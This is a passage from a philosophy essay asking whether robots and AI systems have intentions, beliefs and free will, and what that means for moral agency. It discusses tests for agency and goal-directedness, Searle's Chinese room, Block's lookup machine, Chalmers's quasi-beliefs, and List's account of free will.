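Orseau and colleagues think a thermostat is a borderline case because "keep the room near the set temperature" and "if it is too cold, start heating" are about equally simple. They contrast it with a network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, that picks strong moves without looking ahead. A mechanical description of this network would be an enormous list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is very short. But the short description predicts nothing unless the person using it can also work out which moves are good, and the comparison of lengths leaves that work out. The formal test has a similar problem, because it doesn't count planning towards the complexity of the agent descriptions. Orseau and colleagues point out that under some ways of weighting the descriptions this could make everything look like an agent, and they suggest a penalty to offset it.

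To test whether the lamp robot plans, we could put a low barrier in its way. The robot can still see the lamp, but to reach the lamp it must first move away from the light and go round the barrier. Suppose it does this in all five trials. A planner model, in which the robot is trying to reach the lamp and takes account of the barrier, gives each detour a probability of 0.9. Under the reflex model, the robot should still move towards the light, so the first move of the detour has a probability of only 1/30. Each trial therefore favours the planner model by 27 to 1, and five trials favour it by 27⁵ to 1, or about 14 million to 1.

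| Model | Ten open trials | Five barrier trials |
|---|---|---|
| Random movement | 0.00000095 | 0.00098 |
| Light-following reflex | 0.013 | 0.00000004 |
| Planner | 0.013 | 0.59 |

The barrier trials rule out the simple reflex, but they don't show that we must explain the robot by what it wants. An engineer might suggest that the robot has a second rule, which makes it back away from any obstacle and go round to the left. The two rules together would predict the detours as well as the planner does, and the advantage of 14 million to 1 would disappear. We could test this suggestion with a barrier that is open only on the right, but the engineer could reply with a third rule. The odds compare an explanation only with the rivals that someone has thought of, so people who say that behaviour requires an intentional explanation should say which other explanations they have ruled out.

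Prior beliefs also matter. Someone who bought the robot in a toyshop might have thought a reflex was a million times more likely than a planner. After the barrier trials, she should favour the planner by only about 14 to 1.

Orseau and colleagues' results show how much can depend on which descriptions are compared. In one run, the triangle seemed to head for one balloon, then changed direction and went to another. When the agent descriptions allowed only one goal per run, the device descriptions predicted this path better. When the agent descriptions allowed the triangle to change its goal, they predicted the same path far better than the device descriptions did.

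Orseau and colleagues also consider what happens if the device descriptions include every possible computer program, whatever its running time. Some of those programs will do the planning that the agent descriptions rely on. An agent description can then beat the device descriptions by no more than a fixed margin, however long the behaviour goes on. A Martian with unlimited computing time would therefore have little reason to prefer agent descriptions, at least for prediction. Orseau and colleagues suggest taking running time into account, which brings the test closer to the situation of people, who have to predict quickly.

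### Changing what the robot's moves do

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that Orseau and colleagues look only at what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water as well as one chosen for the job, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues therefore define agents as systems that would change how they choose if their actions had different effects.

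Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can try to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse tries to go right, it gets the cheese with a probability of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it tries to go left, the probability is 0.3. If the experimenters then put the cheese on the left 90% of the time and let the mouse learn this over many trials, a mouse that was going right to get the cheese will start going left.

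Kenton and colleagues also use such changes to separate what an agent wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means. Suppose the mouse got the cheese equally often wherever it ended up. If it then stopped adjusting to changes in the ice, we could conclude that it had cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese. They prove that a series of such experiments can identify a system's decisions and goals, but the proof applies only to agents that always choose the best option and can find out about every change, and few real animals or robots can do that.

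An ordinary thermostat fails the test because it doesn't adapt when its actions have different effects. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still turn the cooler on when the room is cold. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent. They reason similarly about many systems that learn by trial and error. The finished system usually can't adapt any more, so only the training process counts as an agent, because it would have produced a different system in a different environment.

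This test and the barrier trials may give different results for the lamp robot. The robot could have gone round the barriers by following a fixed policy that already covered them. To test it now, we could swap the wires to its motors, so that every command moves it the opposite way, and let it practise. It passes if it learns to reach the lamp again. A robot with a fixed model of its own motors will fail, however well it planned before. Likewise, a care robot with a fixed program might protect its patient for years in ways that nobody could explain without mentioning intentions. It could pass Sullins's intention test without being an agent by this definition.

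### Which goal, and how hard is it trying?

The lamp robot might be seeking the lamp, any bright light, or warmth. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that every test for goals has this problem, because one can always state a goal more precisely. A mouse might want this piece of cheese or any cheese, and a tennis player might want to win or to win by a certain margin. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score only shows how well a formal model fits a system.

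Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the score depends on the list of goals. A bright lamp that gives off no heat would help to separate light from warmth, but it would leave many finer distinctions open. Still, people who use the same list and the same data will get the same score, so the choice of list doesn't make the result arbitrary. They also point out that the calculations quickly become intractable when two agents respond to each other. This is a serious practical limit for a test of care robots, because the robots, patients and nurses would all be responding to one another.

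A system may also score low because it is incompetent rather than because it isn't trying. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) separates the two by defining goal-directedness as a system's willingness to use the abilities it has. According to Rajcic and Søgaard, the researchers first estimate a system's abilities in controlled tasks, then work out the best that a system with those abilities could do. They found that most of the models they tested from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were not fully goal-directed. By this standard, the lamp robot's one mistake in ten wouldn't count against it if its sensors were too poor for it to do better.

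In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the behaviour of OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B and examined its internals. They gave it a text map of a grid and asked it to move to a goal square one step at a time. It made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting the grid made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to quirks of particular layouts. When it needed a key to open a door on the way, it reached the goal every time.

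Then they removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. Someone who had seen only the runs with the door would have had no reason to doubt that the model wanted the key only to reach the goal. The runs without the door make other explanations worth considering, such as a habit of approaching keys.

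Arghal and colleagues also trained probes, small programs that try to read information from a model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map that included the positions of the model and the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. A model doesn't necessarily use the information a probe can read, so the result doesn't prove that the map guided the moves. But such evidence could help when two explanations predict behaviour equally well. If engineers found that the lamp robot stored the layout of the room and consulted it before each move, they would have reason to prefer the planner explanation to the one based on a reflex with extra rules.

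### Systematic flexibility

Nye and Yoldas (2021), in *Artificial Moral Patients*, would not count the lamp robot as a true intentional system, because even if it gets round every barrier, it only ever does one thing. They are interested in moral patients rather than moral agents, but they begin with the same problem about explanation, that anyone can describe a thermostat as having beliefs. They think a true intentional system is one whose representations and goals are indispensable to the best explanation of what it does, and that only a systematically flexible system meets this condition. In such a system, each representation and goal can combine with many others to produce many kinds of behaviour.

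Nye and Yoldas use chess as an example. A person who sees that a bishop has moved is using an idea of movement that also applies to buses and furniture, whereas the states of a chess program affect only its play. We say those states are about bishops and winning because we built the program for chess, but Nye and Yoldas think nothing in the program itself gives them such a definite meaning. Dennett had made a similar point about a thermostat switch, which could just as well control a water tank.

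To say what flexible representations and goals are, they adopt a theory called success semantics, which the philosopher J. T. Whyte developed:

- A state represents that something is the case if it tends to combine with the system's goals to cause behaviour that would achieve those goals if that thing were the case. If Mary wants exactly one desk in her room and believes that there is already one there, she will turn down another. If she wanted an empty room, the same belief would lead her to get rid of the desk.
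- A state is a goal if it tends to combine with the system's representations to cause behaviour that would bring about a certain result if those representations were accurate.
- A basic goal is one that goes away when the system achieves it, in a way that makes the system more likely to repeat whatever worked. When someone who craves the taste of cherries gets it, the craving stops and she learns how to satisfy it next time. A blow to the stomach might also stop the craving, but it wouldn't teach her to seek out blows.

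Whyte needs basic goals because the other two definitions would otherwise explain representations and goals only in terms of each other.

Flexibility also makes it harder to keep explaining a robot's behaviour by adding rules. Suppose the lamp robot had ten goals, such as charging its battery and staying cool, and could face twenty situations, with a different response for each combination of goal and situation. A list of reflexes would need 200 entries. An intentional description would need only the ten goals, twenty beliefs about the situation and a way of combining them. An eleventh goal would add twenty entries to the list but only one to the intentional description. The engineer who adds a rule after every trial may always be able to add another, but her explanation of a flexible robot will soon be much longer than an intentional one.

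Nye and Yoldas don't say exactly how flexible a system must be. They think vertebrates, octopuses, bees and spiders all qualify. In 2021 they thought it extremely unlikely that any AI system did, because each could do only a narrow range of tasks. They expected exploration robots and personal assistants to be among the systems most likely to qualify in the future.

The definition of basic goals is the least convincing part of the theory. A robot with a fixed program never becomes more likely to repeat what worked, so by this definition it has no basic goals. Since all other goals and representations depend on basic goals, the robot would have none of those either, even if it could plan for any goal we gave it. One could drop the learning requirement, but would then need another way to identify basic goals.

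With or without that requirement, systematic flexibility is a different standard from being hard to predict. A chess program that no human can beat does not meet the flexibility standard. The care robot that adapts to outings, fires and escapes comes closer, because it uses its information about the patient in several different ways.

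## Can an intentional explanation be true if real intentionality is left open?

Suppose a care robot moves to the front door as a patient reaches for his coat, and his daughter says, "It went to the door because it believed he was leaving." An explanation of this kind is true only if both of the claims joined by "because" are true. The road can't be wet because it rained if it didn't rain. So if the daughter's explanation is true, the robot believed that her father was leaving, and since a belief is about something, the robot had a state with intentionality. But Sullins wanted to leave open whether robots have such states.

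The difficulty wouldn't arise if the daughter only wanted a prediction. Sailors who steer by the stars can suppose that the sky turns around a fixed earth and still reach port. But Sullins says that the robot's apparent belief must lead it to act, which is a claim about why the robot moved. If we don't know whether the robot believed anything, it seems we don't know whether the daughter's explanation is true either.

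She could say that her explanation is useful rather than true. She could also accept a less demanding standard for belief, look inside the robot for something that functions as a belief, or use a word other than "belief".

### Explanations that are useful but not true

Instrumentalists think mental terms are tools for prediction and need not name anything real. An instrumentalist can use the daughter's explanation to predict that the robot will step aside if she says she is taking her father out, without accepting that the robot believes anything. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) similarly allow "as-if" descriptions of what AI systems do. They treat whether a system really has a capacity as a separate question, to be asked of each capacity.

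People often explain things in terms they don't take literally. Someone who says that it got dark because the sun went down knows that the earth turned, and could say so if asked. Searle's gardener could likewise explain that dry grass soaks up water. The daughter may have no such explanation. If we tell her that the robot has no beliefs, she can say only that something in it makes it act as if it believed her father was leaving.

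A related view treats talk about machines' minds as make-believe. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, argues that what chatbots produce is literally meaningless, but that it has meaning within a pretence that their users keep up. People can learn facts through pretence. For example, someone who says that Lecce is on the heel of Italy pretends that the country is a boot, but still tells us where Lecce is. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* similarly argues that language models can't plausibly have the intentions that meaning requires, but that people can still gain knowledge from their outputs.

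These views leave entirely open whether the robot has a mind, but they don't support Sullins's claim that it would be a moral agent. If "it meant to hurt him" is a convenient fiction, it might justify us in pretending that the robot is a moral agent, but not in saying that it is one. The pretence about Italy is also informative only because the coastline really has that shape. If pretending that the robot has beliefs is informative too, something about the robot must make it so, and we would like to know what.

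### Searle's case against as-if explanations

Searle thinks that as-if ascriptions explain nothing. Water running down a hill behaves as if it wanted to reach the bottom and was clever at finding the easiest way, but gravity and the shape of the ground determine which side of a boulder it takes. He makes a similar point about plants, which turn towards a window as if they wanted light. The cause is a hormone, auxin, which makes the cells on the shaded side grow longer. Plants that turn towards the light survive better, which helps explain why so many plants do it, but it doesn't follow that any plant turns in order to survive.

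He argues, roughly, that everything follows the laws of nature and so behaves with some regularity, and that we can describe anything regular as if it had a goal. Because such a description fits everything, it can't explain why one thing behaves differently from another. The mechanism does explain this, and it would work the same way if nobody had mentioned goals.

Some intentional descriptions fit better than others, so the claim that they fit everything is hasty. Assuming that the small robot was seeking the lamp predicted its movements far better than assuming that it was seeking the opposite wall would have. Searle's point about mechanisms is harder to answer. However well the planner model predicted the robot's detours, something in its circuits sent it round the barrier. If nothing in those circuits functioned as a belief, "because it believed the way was blocked" doesn't name a cause.

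In his best-known argument, the Chinese room (1980), Searle imagines a man who knows no Chinese and sits in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He looks up the shapes, copies out the ones the rulebook prescribes, and passes them back. His answers are so good that the people outside think they are writing to a Chinese speaker, but he understands neither the questions nor his answers. A computer running a program also only manipulates symbols according to rules, so Searle concludes that running a program isn't enough for understanding.

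*Term Paper Topics*, a philosophy handout from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, sets out a version of the argument in terms of intentionality. In this version, minds have original intentionality, but computation is manipulating symbols by rules, which gives at most derived intentionality.

The usual objection is that the man is only part of a system that includes the rulebook and his notes, and that the whole system might understand Chinese. Searle replies that the man could memorise the book and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. His critics can say that the man's head would contain a second set of beliefs, which he couldn't report in English. Neither side is likely to persuade the other, because they disagree about whether manipulating symbols could ever amount to understanding. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber calls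 Searle's view on this "an article of faith" (*The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, 2007).

Searle's Chinese room argument is about what the symbols mean to the man in the room. Even if Searle is right, the rulebook helps cause the answers, and one could still ask whether any part of it keeps track of, say, who the questions are about.

### Does anyone have original intentionality?

Dennett replied that humans don't have original intentionality either. He gives the example of a drinks machine that accepts American quarters. When a quarter drops in, the machine goes into a certain state, which its makers would take to mean that it has received a quarter. Then someone ships the machine to Panama, where people use it for quarter-balboas, which have the same size and weight. The same state now means that the machine has received a quarter-balboa, and if an American quarter triggers it, that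 is an error. Nothing inside the machine has changed, so the state's meaning depends on what people use the machine for.

Searle can agree, since this is ordinary derived intentionality. But Dennett then imagines someone who wants to live until the twenty-fifth century and builds a robot to look after the capsule in which she will be frozen. She can't foresee what the robot will have to deal with, so she makes it able to find energy, avoid danger and form its own plans. By Searle's standard, its goals would still be derived from hers. But biologists such as Richard Dawkins describe our own bodies as survival machines that natural selection built to preserve genes. Dennett says that if the robot's intentionality is derived because something else gave it its purpose, then ours is derived too.

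Searle answers that natural selection has no purposes, so nobody can derive real ones from it. Dennett agrees that natural selection understands nothing, but he thinks meaning ultimately had to come from mindless things. In a passage List quotes, he says of our cells that "we are each made of mindless robots and nothing else".

Dennett is right that something made of mindless parts can have a mind, since people are made of such parts. But Searle never denied this. He thinks brains produce intentionality through their biology, much as stomachs digest food, and he could accept that evolution gave us such brains. The drinks machine shows that some states have no definite meaning of their own, but we need a further argument to conclude that no state does.

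If Dennett is right, the entailment causes no trouble. On his interpretivism, to have beliefs is to be well interpreted as having them. If the daughter can predict much of what the robot does by treating it as a believer, then it has beliefs, and her explanation may be literally true. But interpretivism settles the question of real intentionality instead of leaving it open, because it denies that there is anything more to find. Sullins could accept this answer, but he would then have no reason to call the robot's beliefs "merely apparent".

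### Quasi-beliefs

The philosopher David Chalmers uses the interpretivist's definition of belief without accepting interpretivism. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes him as saying that language models plausibly have beliefs and desires if interpretivism is true, but that most philosophers don't think being interpretable as having beliefs is enough to have them. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers therefore ascribes "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires" to these models. A system has a quasi-belief that p if its behaviour is interpretable, under an appropriate scheme, as that of something that believes p. An interpretivist would call this a belief, but Chalmers doesn't say whether it is one.

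The daughter can now say that the robot went to the door because it quasi-believed that her father was leaving. This entails only that the robot had a quasi-belief, which she can check by watching it. Quasi-beliefs are probably the closest thing in the literature to Sullins's merely apparent beliefs. But having quasi-beliefs doesn't rule out having real ones. By Chalmers's definition, the daughter has quasi-beliefs too, because her behaviour can be interpreted in the same way.

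Such explanations can be informative even though they may seem circular. The robot has the quasi-belief because it behaves as if her father were leaving, and going to the door is part of that behaviour. We commonly explain things this way, as when we say that a glass broke because it was brittle. Ned Block reports in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that Gilbert Ryle took brittleness to be merely the fact of breaking easily, not a cause of breaking. Even on Ryle's view, we learn from the explanation that the blow needn't have been hard and that we should be careful with the other glasses. Similarly, the daughter can infer from the quasi-belief that the robot will probably go back to its corner if she tells it her father is only hanging up his coat.

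Searle is therefore wrong if he means that as-if explanations tell us nothing. But a materials scientist can also explain what makes the glass brittle, and two materials with different structures may be equally brittle. A quasi-belief likewise leaves open what in the robot makes it behave this way. Chalmers also takes up that question in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), where he argues that researchers should interpret the mechanisms of AI systems, as well as their behaviour, in terms of attitudes such as belief and desire. One reason he gives is safety, since people need to know what goals a system has.

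### Belief as an inner role

Functionalists define a mental state by its causal role. On this view, the belief that it is raining is a state that rain tends to cause through the senses and that, together with a wish to stay dry, makes someone pick up an umbrella.

Block describes the standard objection, from Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach, to defining a belief or a desire as a tendency to behave in certain ways. We can't say how a desire will affect behaviour without mentioning the person's other mental states. For example, someone who wants an ice cream will take the cone you hold out only if she believes that it is ice cream and not axle grease, and she may still refuse it if she doesn't want to owe you a favour. Functionalists therefore define all these states together.

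Interpretivists can accept that beliefs and desires work together. They disagree with functionalists about two systems that behave identically but work differently inside. Shieber compares having a cold with being fluent in Italian. A boy who coughs and stays in bed may not have a cold, because a cold is more than its symptoms. But it would be silly to say that someone who has just chatted with you for an hour in perfect Italian is only pretending to be fluent. Interpretivists think having beliefs is like being fluent, while functionalists think it is more like having a cold, because the outward signs need the right kind of cause.

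Block (1978) objected that functionalism ascribes minds too freely. He imagined the people of China linked by radio, each doing the job of one neuron and together controlling an artificial body. They would have the causal organisation of a brain, but it is hard to believe that the whole arrangement could feel pain. The claim that it could keep track of the weather is less obviously absurd. Someone who shares Block's doubt about pain can still be a functionalist about belief.

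### Block's lookup machine

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* describes a machine that talks like an intelligent person but only looks up its replies. Block uses it to argue against the idea that a machine is intelligent if it can respond sensibly to whatever anyone types, as in Alan Turing's test, where a judge converses by text with a machine and a person and tries to tell them apart.

Block imagines a machine that stores every conversation people could type in an hour in which one side's contributions all make sense. A large team of programmers compiles the list, perhaps using the answers his Aunt Bertha would give. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the judge replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and prints the fourth sentence of one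 of them. It can continue like this for an hour without giving a foolish answer, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster".

Programmers often use small lookup tables. The online essay *GAZP vs. GLUT* describes one with 10,000 entries that lists the product of every pair of numbers from 1 to 100. A program that multiplies has to calculate 37 × 48, whereas the table already contains the answer, 1,776.

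Block objects that the machine does no thinking. He doesn't object that people built it or that it works differently from us, and he says it would be crude chauvinism to call Martians unintelligent because their minds worked differently. If the machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that exact pun for that point in the conversation. Block compares the machine to a man called Jones who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. If we explain Jones's brilliant sacrifice by a plan to trap the king, that plan may well have existed, but a grandmaster made it.

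A lookup machine could also control a robot. Block argues that we could divide sensory input into small enough steps that only a finite number of sequences would be possible in a given time. A care robot could then compare everything its cameras and microphones have recorded with a stored list of such sequences, and do what the list prescribes. The daughter could predict the robot very well by treating it as a believer, and would have no other practical way to predict it. The robot would have quasi-beliefs, and an interpretivist who looks only at behaviour should say it has beliefs.

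But nothing inside the lookup robot affects its actions the way the belief that her father is leaving affects a person's. A person with this belief goes to the door, finds his keys and says "he's off out" if anyone asks. If she loses the belief, all of this changes. The robot has a separate entry for each action, so someone could delete the entry that sends it to the door, and it would still say that he was off out. If "because it believed he was leaving" is meant to name a cause inside the robot, that explanation is false.

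### Does it matter that nobody could build it?

The table would have to be enormous. If each word of a 100-word exchange can be any of 10,000 words, there are 10,000¹⁰⁰, or 10⁴⁰⁰, possible exchanges. The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block mentions some ways to save space. If everyone used Basic English, which has 850 words, there would be about 10²⁹³ exchanges. The machine could also store just one reply to each thing the judge might type. If the judge typed half of the 100 words, a vocabulary of 10,000 would then require about 10²⁰⁰ branches.

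Most of these strings of words are gibberish, and a judge would be unlikely to type them. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, allows for this by counting only five bits of information per word. At 200 words a minute, that makes about 16.7 bits a second, so the machine needs roughly

number of entries = 2^(16.7 × length of the conversation in seconds)

Each extra second of conversation makes the table about 100,000 times larger. Shieber supposes that the whole universe is filled with memory, with one bit in every Planck volume, a unit of space far smaller than an atom. This gives about 10¹⁸⁴ bits, enough for a 37-second conversation. If the universe were ten times wider, the machine would last less than a second longer. The machine would also have to fetch its answers before the conversation ended, and because no signal can travel faster than light,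 Shieber lowers the limit to about 27 seconds. A machine one mile in radius, with a more realistic density of storage, would last less than six seconds.

Block had already replied that it doesn't matter whether the lookup robot could be built, because an account of what intelligence is must be right about every conceivable case, including those that physics rules out. The same goes for interpretivism. If believing something just is being interpretable as believing it, then the lookup robot would have beliefs. Dennett, quoted in *GAZP vs. GLUT*, calls the table a "fantasy", but that doesn't settle whether such a robot would believe anything.

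The size of the lookup table does matter when we judge real machines. Shieber accepts that Block's machine is conceivable, but argues that since nobody could build one, a machine that holds a long conversation must be doing something other than looking up answers. Its good behaviour is therefore evidence about how it works inside. Shieber claims only that Block's machine gives us no practical reason to distrust Turing's test, not that he has shown passing the test to be enough for intelligence.

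There are simpler ways to seem intelligent, however. Block describes a program of about two hundred lines, written by Joseph Weizenbaum, that imitates a psychiatrist by looking for key words. If a user types "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else comes to mind when she thinks of her father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block suggests combining such tricks with a fairly small table. A machine like that would struggle in a long conversation with a suspicious judge, but a care robot has many short conversations about meals, pills and coats with patients who aren't testing it. We might therefore learn little about how it works from ordinary use.

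### How much must go on inside?

Block considers a proposal that would rule out the lookup machine by defining intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly using a method that doesn't need exponentially more resources as the conversation gets longer. He points out that this concedes his main claim, since the added condition is about how the machine works inside.

Hanoch Ben-Yami disagrees with Block, arguing in *Behaviorism and psychologism* that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, shows its lack of intelligence. One might, for instance, ask it about this morning's news, which the programmers could not have known. Block replies that they could have had it play a Robinson Crusoe who has heard no news for twenty-five years. A real person in that position couldn't discuss this morning's news either, and we wouldn't think him any less intelligent. Ben-Yami therefore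 needs a difference in linguistic behaviour that the programmers couldn't hide by choosing another character.

Saying what a machine needs inside is much harder than seeing that a table isn't enough. Block says only that his machine lacks the "richness" of information processing that intelligence requires, which perhaps has to do with general principles of learning and problem solving. In 1981 he also doubted that a computer would be intelligent if it reproduced a person's behaviour by calculating the path of every particle in her body, or the activity of every neuron, even though it wouldn't need an exponentially growing table. Shieber reports that Block later thought his remarks about a machine that simulated a person's psychology went too far. A functionalist has good reason to disagree with the original doubts, at least about the simulated neurons, since the simulation could contain states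 that interact much as the person's beliefs do.

### Evidence of agency rather than a definition

Christian List defends a version of Dennett's approach that avoids the trouble with the lookup robot. He worries that Dennett's definition of an intentional system makes agency depend on the observer, and he thinks agency is a real capacity of a system. If the intentional stance explains a system well, and especially if we can't explain the system without it, that is evidence that the system has this capacity, but it isn't what having the capacity consists in.

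He compares this with his driving licence, which indicates that he can drive, though being able to drive doesn't consist in having a licence. Similarly, physicists believe in gravity because it explains so much, but they don't think gravity consists in being a good explanation.

This fits our intuitions about the lookup robot. Before anyone opened it, the daughter had excellent evidence that it had beliefs. When the engineers find only a table inside, they can tell her that the evidence was misleading, as a forged licence would be. If belief were defined as interpretability, she would not have been wrong.

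The engineers will find some kind of mechanism in any robot, but List argues that a correct description of the mechanism doesn't make a description in terms of beliefs and goals incorrect. Software engineers talk about what an application is doing even though electric currents run through every part of it. But the beliefs and goals must make a difference to what the system does. List calls a state the difference-making cause of an action if the agent would not have acted without it, and would still have acted with it in other, similar circumstances. He uses this as one of his conditions for free will, but it is also a good test of the daughter's explanation.

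The comparison with gravity commits List to more than Sullins is committed to. A physicist who explains the tides by gravity accepts that gravity exists. Likewise, if we accept the daughter's explanation on List's terms, we accept that the robot has beliefs, though new evidence might change our minds.

### Which questions can stay open?

Suppose the engineers open an ordinary care robot with no giant lookup table. They find a stored value that changes whenever the daughter's father gets ready to go out. When they set it to "leaving" while he is asleep in his chair, the robot goes to the door, gets his coat and tells the daughter he is leaving. The same thing happens at different times of day. When they fix the value at "staying" while he walks out, the robot does nothing. By List's test, they have found a state that makes the difference. They would find no such state in the lookup robot,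 because no single value there controls all those actions.

The engineers can reach this conclusion without knowing whether the robot feels anything or whether the value has original intentionality. Searle could accept every result and say that the value is about her father only because the designers set it up that way. He could also refuse to call the value a belief, but he would have no reason to deny that it made the robot go to the door.

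The daughter can therefore give an explanation that Searle and a functionalist would both accept: the robot went to the door because it was in a state that tracks whether her father is leaving and guides how it responds. A functionalist will say that this is what she meant by "believed". Searle ties the question of original intentionality to the question of consciousness, because he thinks that only states that could in principle become conscious are genuinely mental, but her explanation can leave both questions open.

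Inner evidence doesn't replace behavioural evidence, though. The engineers know that the value tracks her father's plans only because they compared it with what he and the robot did. Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that methods for reading beliefs and desires directly from the internals of language models are too fragile to be used alone.

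Dennett might say that the daughter can also leave inner causes open. In his stockbroker example, we can explain the market's response to the order without knowing how the broker's brain works. This is enough for many purposes, but not for deciding who the moral agent is. If the lookup robot shuts her father outside in the snow, some programmer wrote the entry for that situation, and any plan to harm him was the programmer's. Similarly, in Block's chess example, a watcher who knows only the moves will credit Jones with a plan that belongs to a grandmaster.

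We also can't leave open everything about what the robot's states mean. Block points out elsewhere that the same movements might be a throw or a dance to shake off ants, depending on what causes them. Similarly, a robot standing in front of a door might be protecting the man inside or imprisoning him. We can learn more by changing the circumstances. If the robot steps aside when there is a fire, or when his daughter comes to fetch him, it is probably guided by something that tracks his safety. That connection to his safety gives its states enough meaning to distinguish help from harm, whether the meaning is original or derived.

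Sullins can therefore allow the robot's beliefs to be "merely apparent" if he means that they may not be conscious and may have no original intentionality, but they must really cause what the robot does. But the lookup robot would pass his intention test, which requires only that observers have to talk about intentions.

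## Can free will be left open as well?

Sullins treats free will much as he treats intentions. He claims that a moral agent doesn't need robust free will, in reply to Selmer Bringsjord, whose laboratory gave its robot PERI a simple moral choice. PERI's program determined whether it dropped a globe, which stood for doing something bad, or held on to it, which stood for doing something good.

Sullins reports Bringsjord's argument that PERI isn't free, however it is programmed. If the program fixes what PERI does, its programmers have determined its actions. They could add a random element so that PERI sometimes surprised them, but then chance would determine what it did. PERI never chooses freely, so Bringsjord concludes that it isn't a moral agent.

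Sullins answers that we are in the same position, because our beliefs, goals and desires come from culture, education and brain chemistry. He describes socialisation as a kind of programming. If being programmed stops PERI from being a moral agent, it stops us too, so he calls the demand for robust free will a "red herring".

This is a good reply to Bringsjord's argument about programs and chance. Suppose a nurse decides to report her own mistake. If the earlier state of her brain fixed her decision, she could no more have kept quiet than PERI could have disobeyed its program. If a random event in her brain made the difference, she had no more control over it than PERI has over a random number. Anyone who thinks human choices escape this dilemma has to explain how, and the explanation might not favour humans. Joseph Emile Nadeau, whom Sullins also discusses, thought an action is free only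 if the agent has fully thought out the reasons for it, as a strictly logical theorem prover would. By that standard, robots could be free but humans are not.

Bringsjord also complains that other people wrote PERI's program. Pointing to the nurse's brain chemistry doesn't answer that, because nobody designed her brain. Her upbringing is a closer parallel, since her parents and teachers did try to shape her.

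### Is an upbringing like a program?

Hakli and Mäkelä (2016), in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, tell the story of a soldier's son who adopts his tyrannical father's values and becomes a mercenary. After a couple of years of killing, he grows uneasy, examines his aims, gives up nearly everything he believed in and becomes a peace activist. This is plausible enough for a man, but Hakli and Mäkelä ask whether we can even imagine it happening to a robot.

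It couldn't happen to PERI, because PERI's programmers chose the act itself, while the father could only instil values and hope that they lasted. But engineers might train a care robot on records of good nursing without deciding what it should do for any particular patient, and it might drop habits that turned out to upset people, which is more like an upbringing. And something the son didn't choose either, perhaps a natural dislike of suffering, must have made him uneasy.

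One remaining difference is that engineers choose a robot's starting point for their own purposes, whereas nobody chose the son's dislike of suffering. We can't tell from Sullins's comparison whether this matters.

Sullins also keeps more of free will than the phrase "red herring" suggests. He says that a robot's will needn't be free at every level of abstraction, but that agents who deal with one another must have comparable free will at the level on which they interact. A robot carer working alongside a human nurse must therefore be about as free as she is in some everyday sense, though he doesn't say what that sense is.

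### Free will as a capacity for choice

Christian List's paper on free will in AI, which he first circulated in December 2024 and which is due to appear in *Synthese*, offers one. List starts from the distinctions that judges draw. They hold a competent adult responsible for a planned crime, but they don't hold a sleepwalker responsible for an accident. They never ask whether the defendant could have broken the laws of nature or had control over everything that formed her character. On his account, something has free will if and only if it meets three conditions:

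- Intentional agency: it can pursue goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- Alternative possibilities: it has different courses of action to choose from.
- Causal control: its beliefs, desires or intentions are the difference-making causes of what it does.

Some compatibilists, who think free will is possible even if earlier events determine everything we do, would drop the second condition. Dennett's example is Martin Luther, who supposedly said that he could do no other when the Church asked him to renounce his criticism of it. Dennett thinks Luther acted freely anyway. List agrees, but thinks Luther could have renounced his views by abandoning his values, which he wasn't prepared to do.

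The third condition is the test the care robot passed when a stored value turned out to control whether it went to the door. List's intention to vote "yes" in a committee also passes, because without it he wouldn't have raised his arm, and with it he would have done so in other, similar circumstances. The exact state of every neuron in his brain does not pass, because if one unimportant neuron had fired slightly later, that state would not have occurred, but his arm would still have gone up.

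An obvious objection is that computers run deterministic algorithms, so a program can only ever do one thing next. Almost 60% of the philosophers in a recent survey called themselves compatibilists, but List can't simply side with them, because he still requires a free agent to have alternatives. He answers that what a system can do depends on the level at which we describe it.

### A program that trades shares

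Suppose an investment firm uses a program to manage a fund. The program reads company reports, forecasts prices, spreads out its purchases to avoid pushing prices up, and adapts when the market changes. One morning it buys shares in a shipping company. The managers explain that it expected freight rates to rise and was trying to increase the fund's value without taking too much risk. If no other explanation does as well, List would count this as good evidence of intentional agency.

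The managers' description leaves out most of what happens in the computer. Suppose 1,000 exact states of the machine fit the description "it expects a modest rise, has cash to spend and is close to its risk limit". Of these, 700 lead the program to buy and 300 lead it to wait. The description therefore allows two outcomes, even though each exact state allows only one. List thinks the possibilities at the level of the description are the ones that matter for free will, as long as we explain the program best by treating it as an agent that makes choices.

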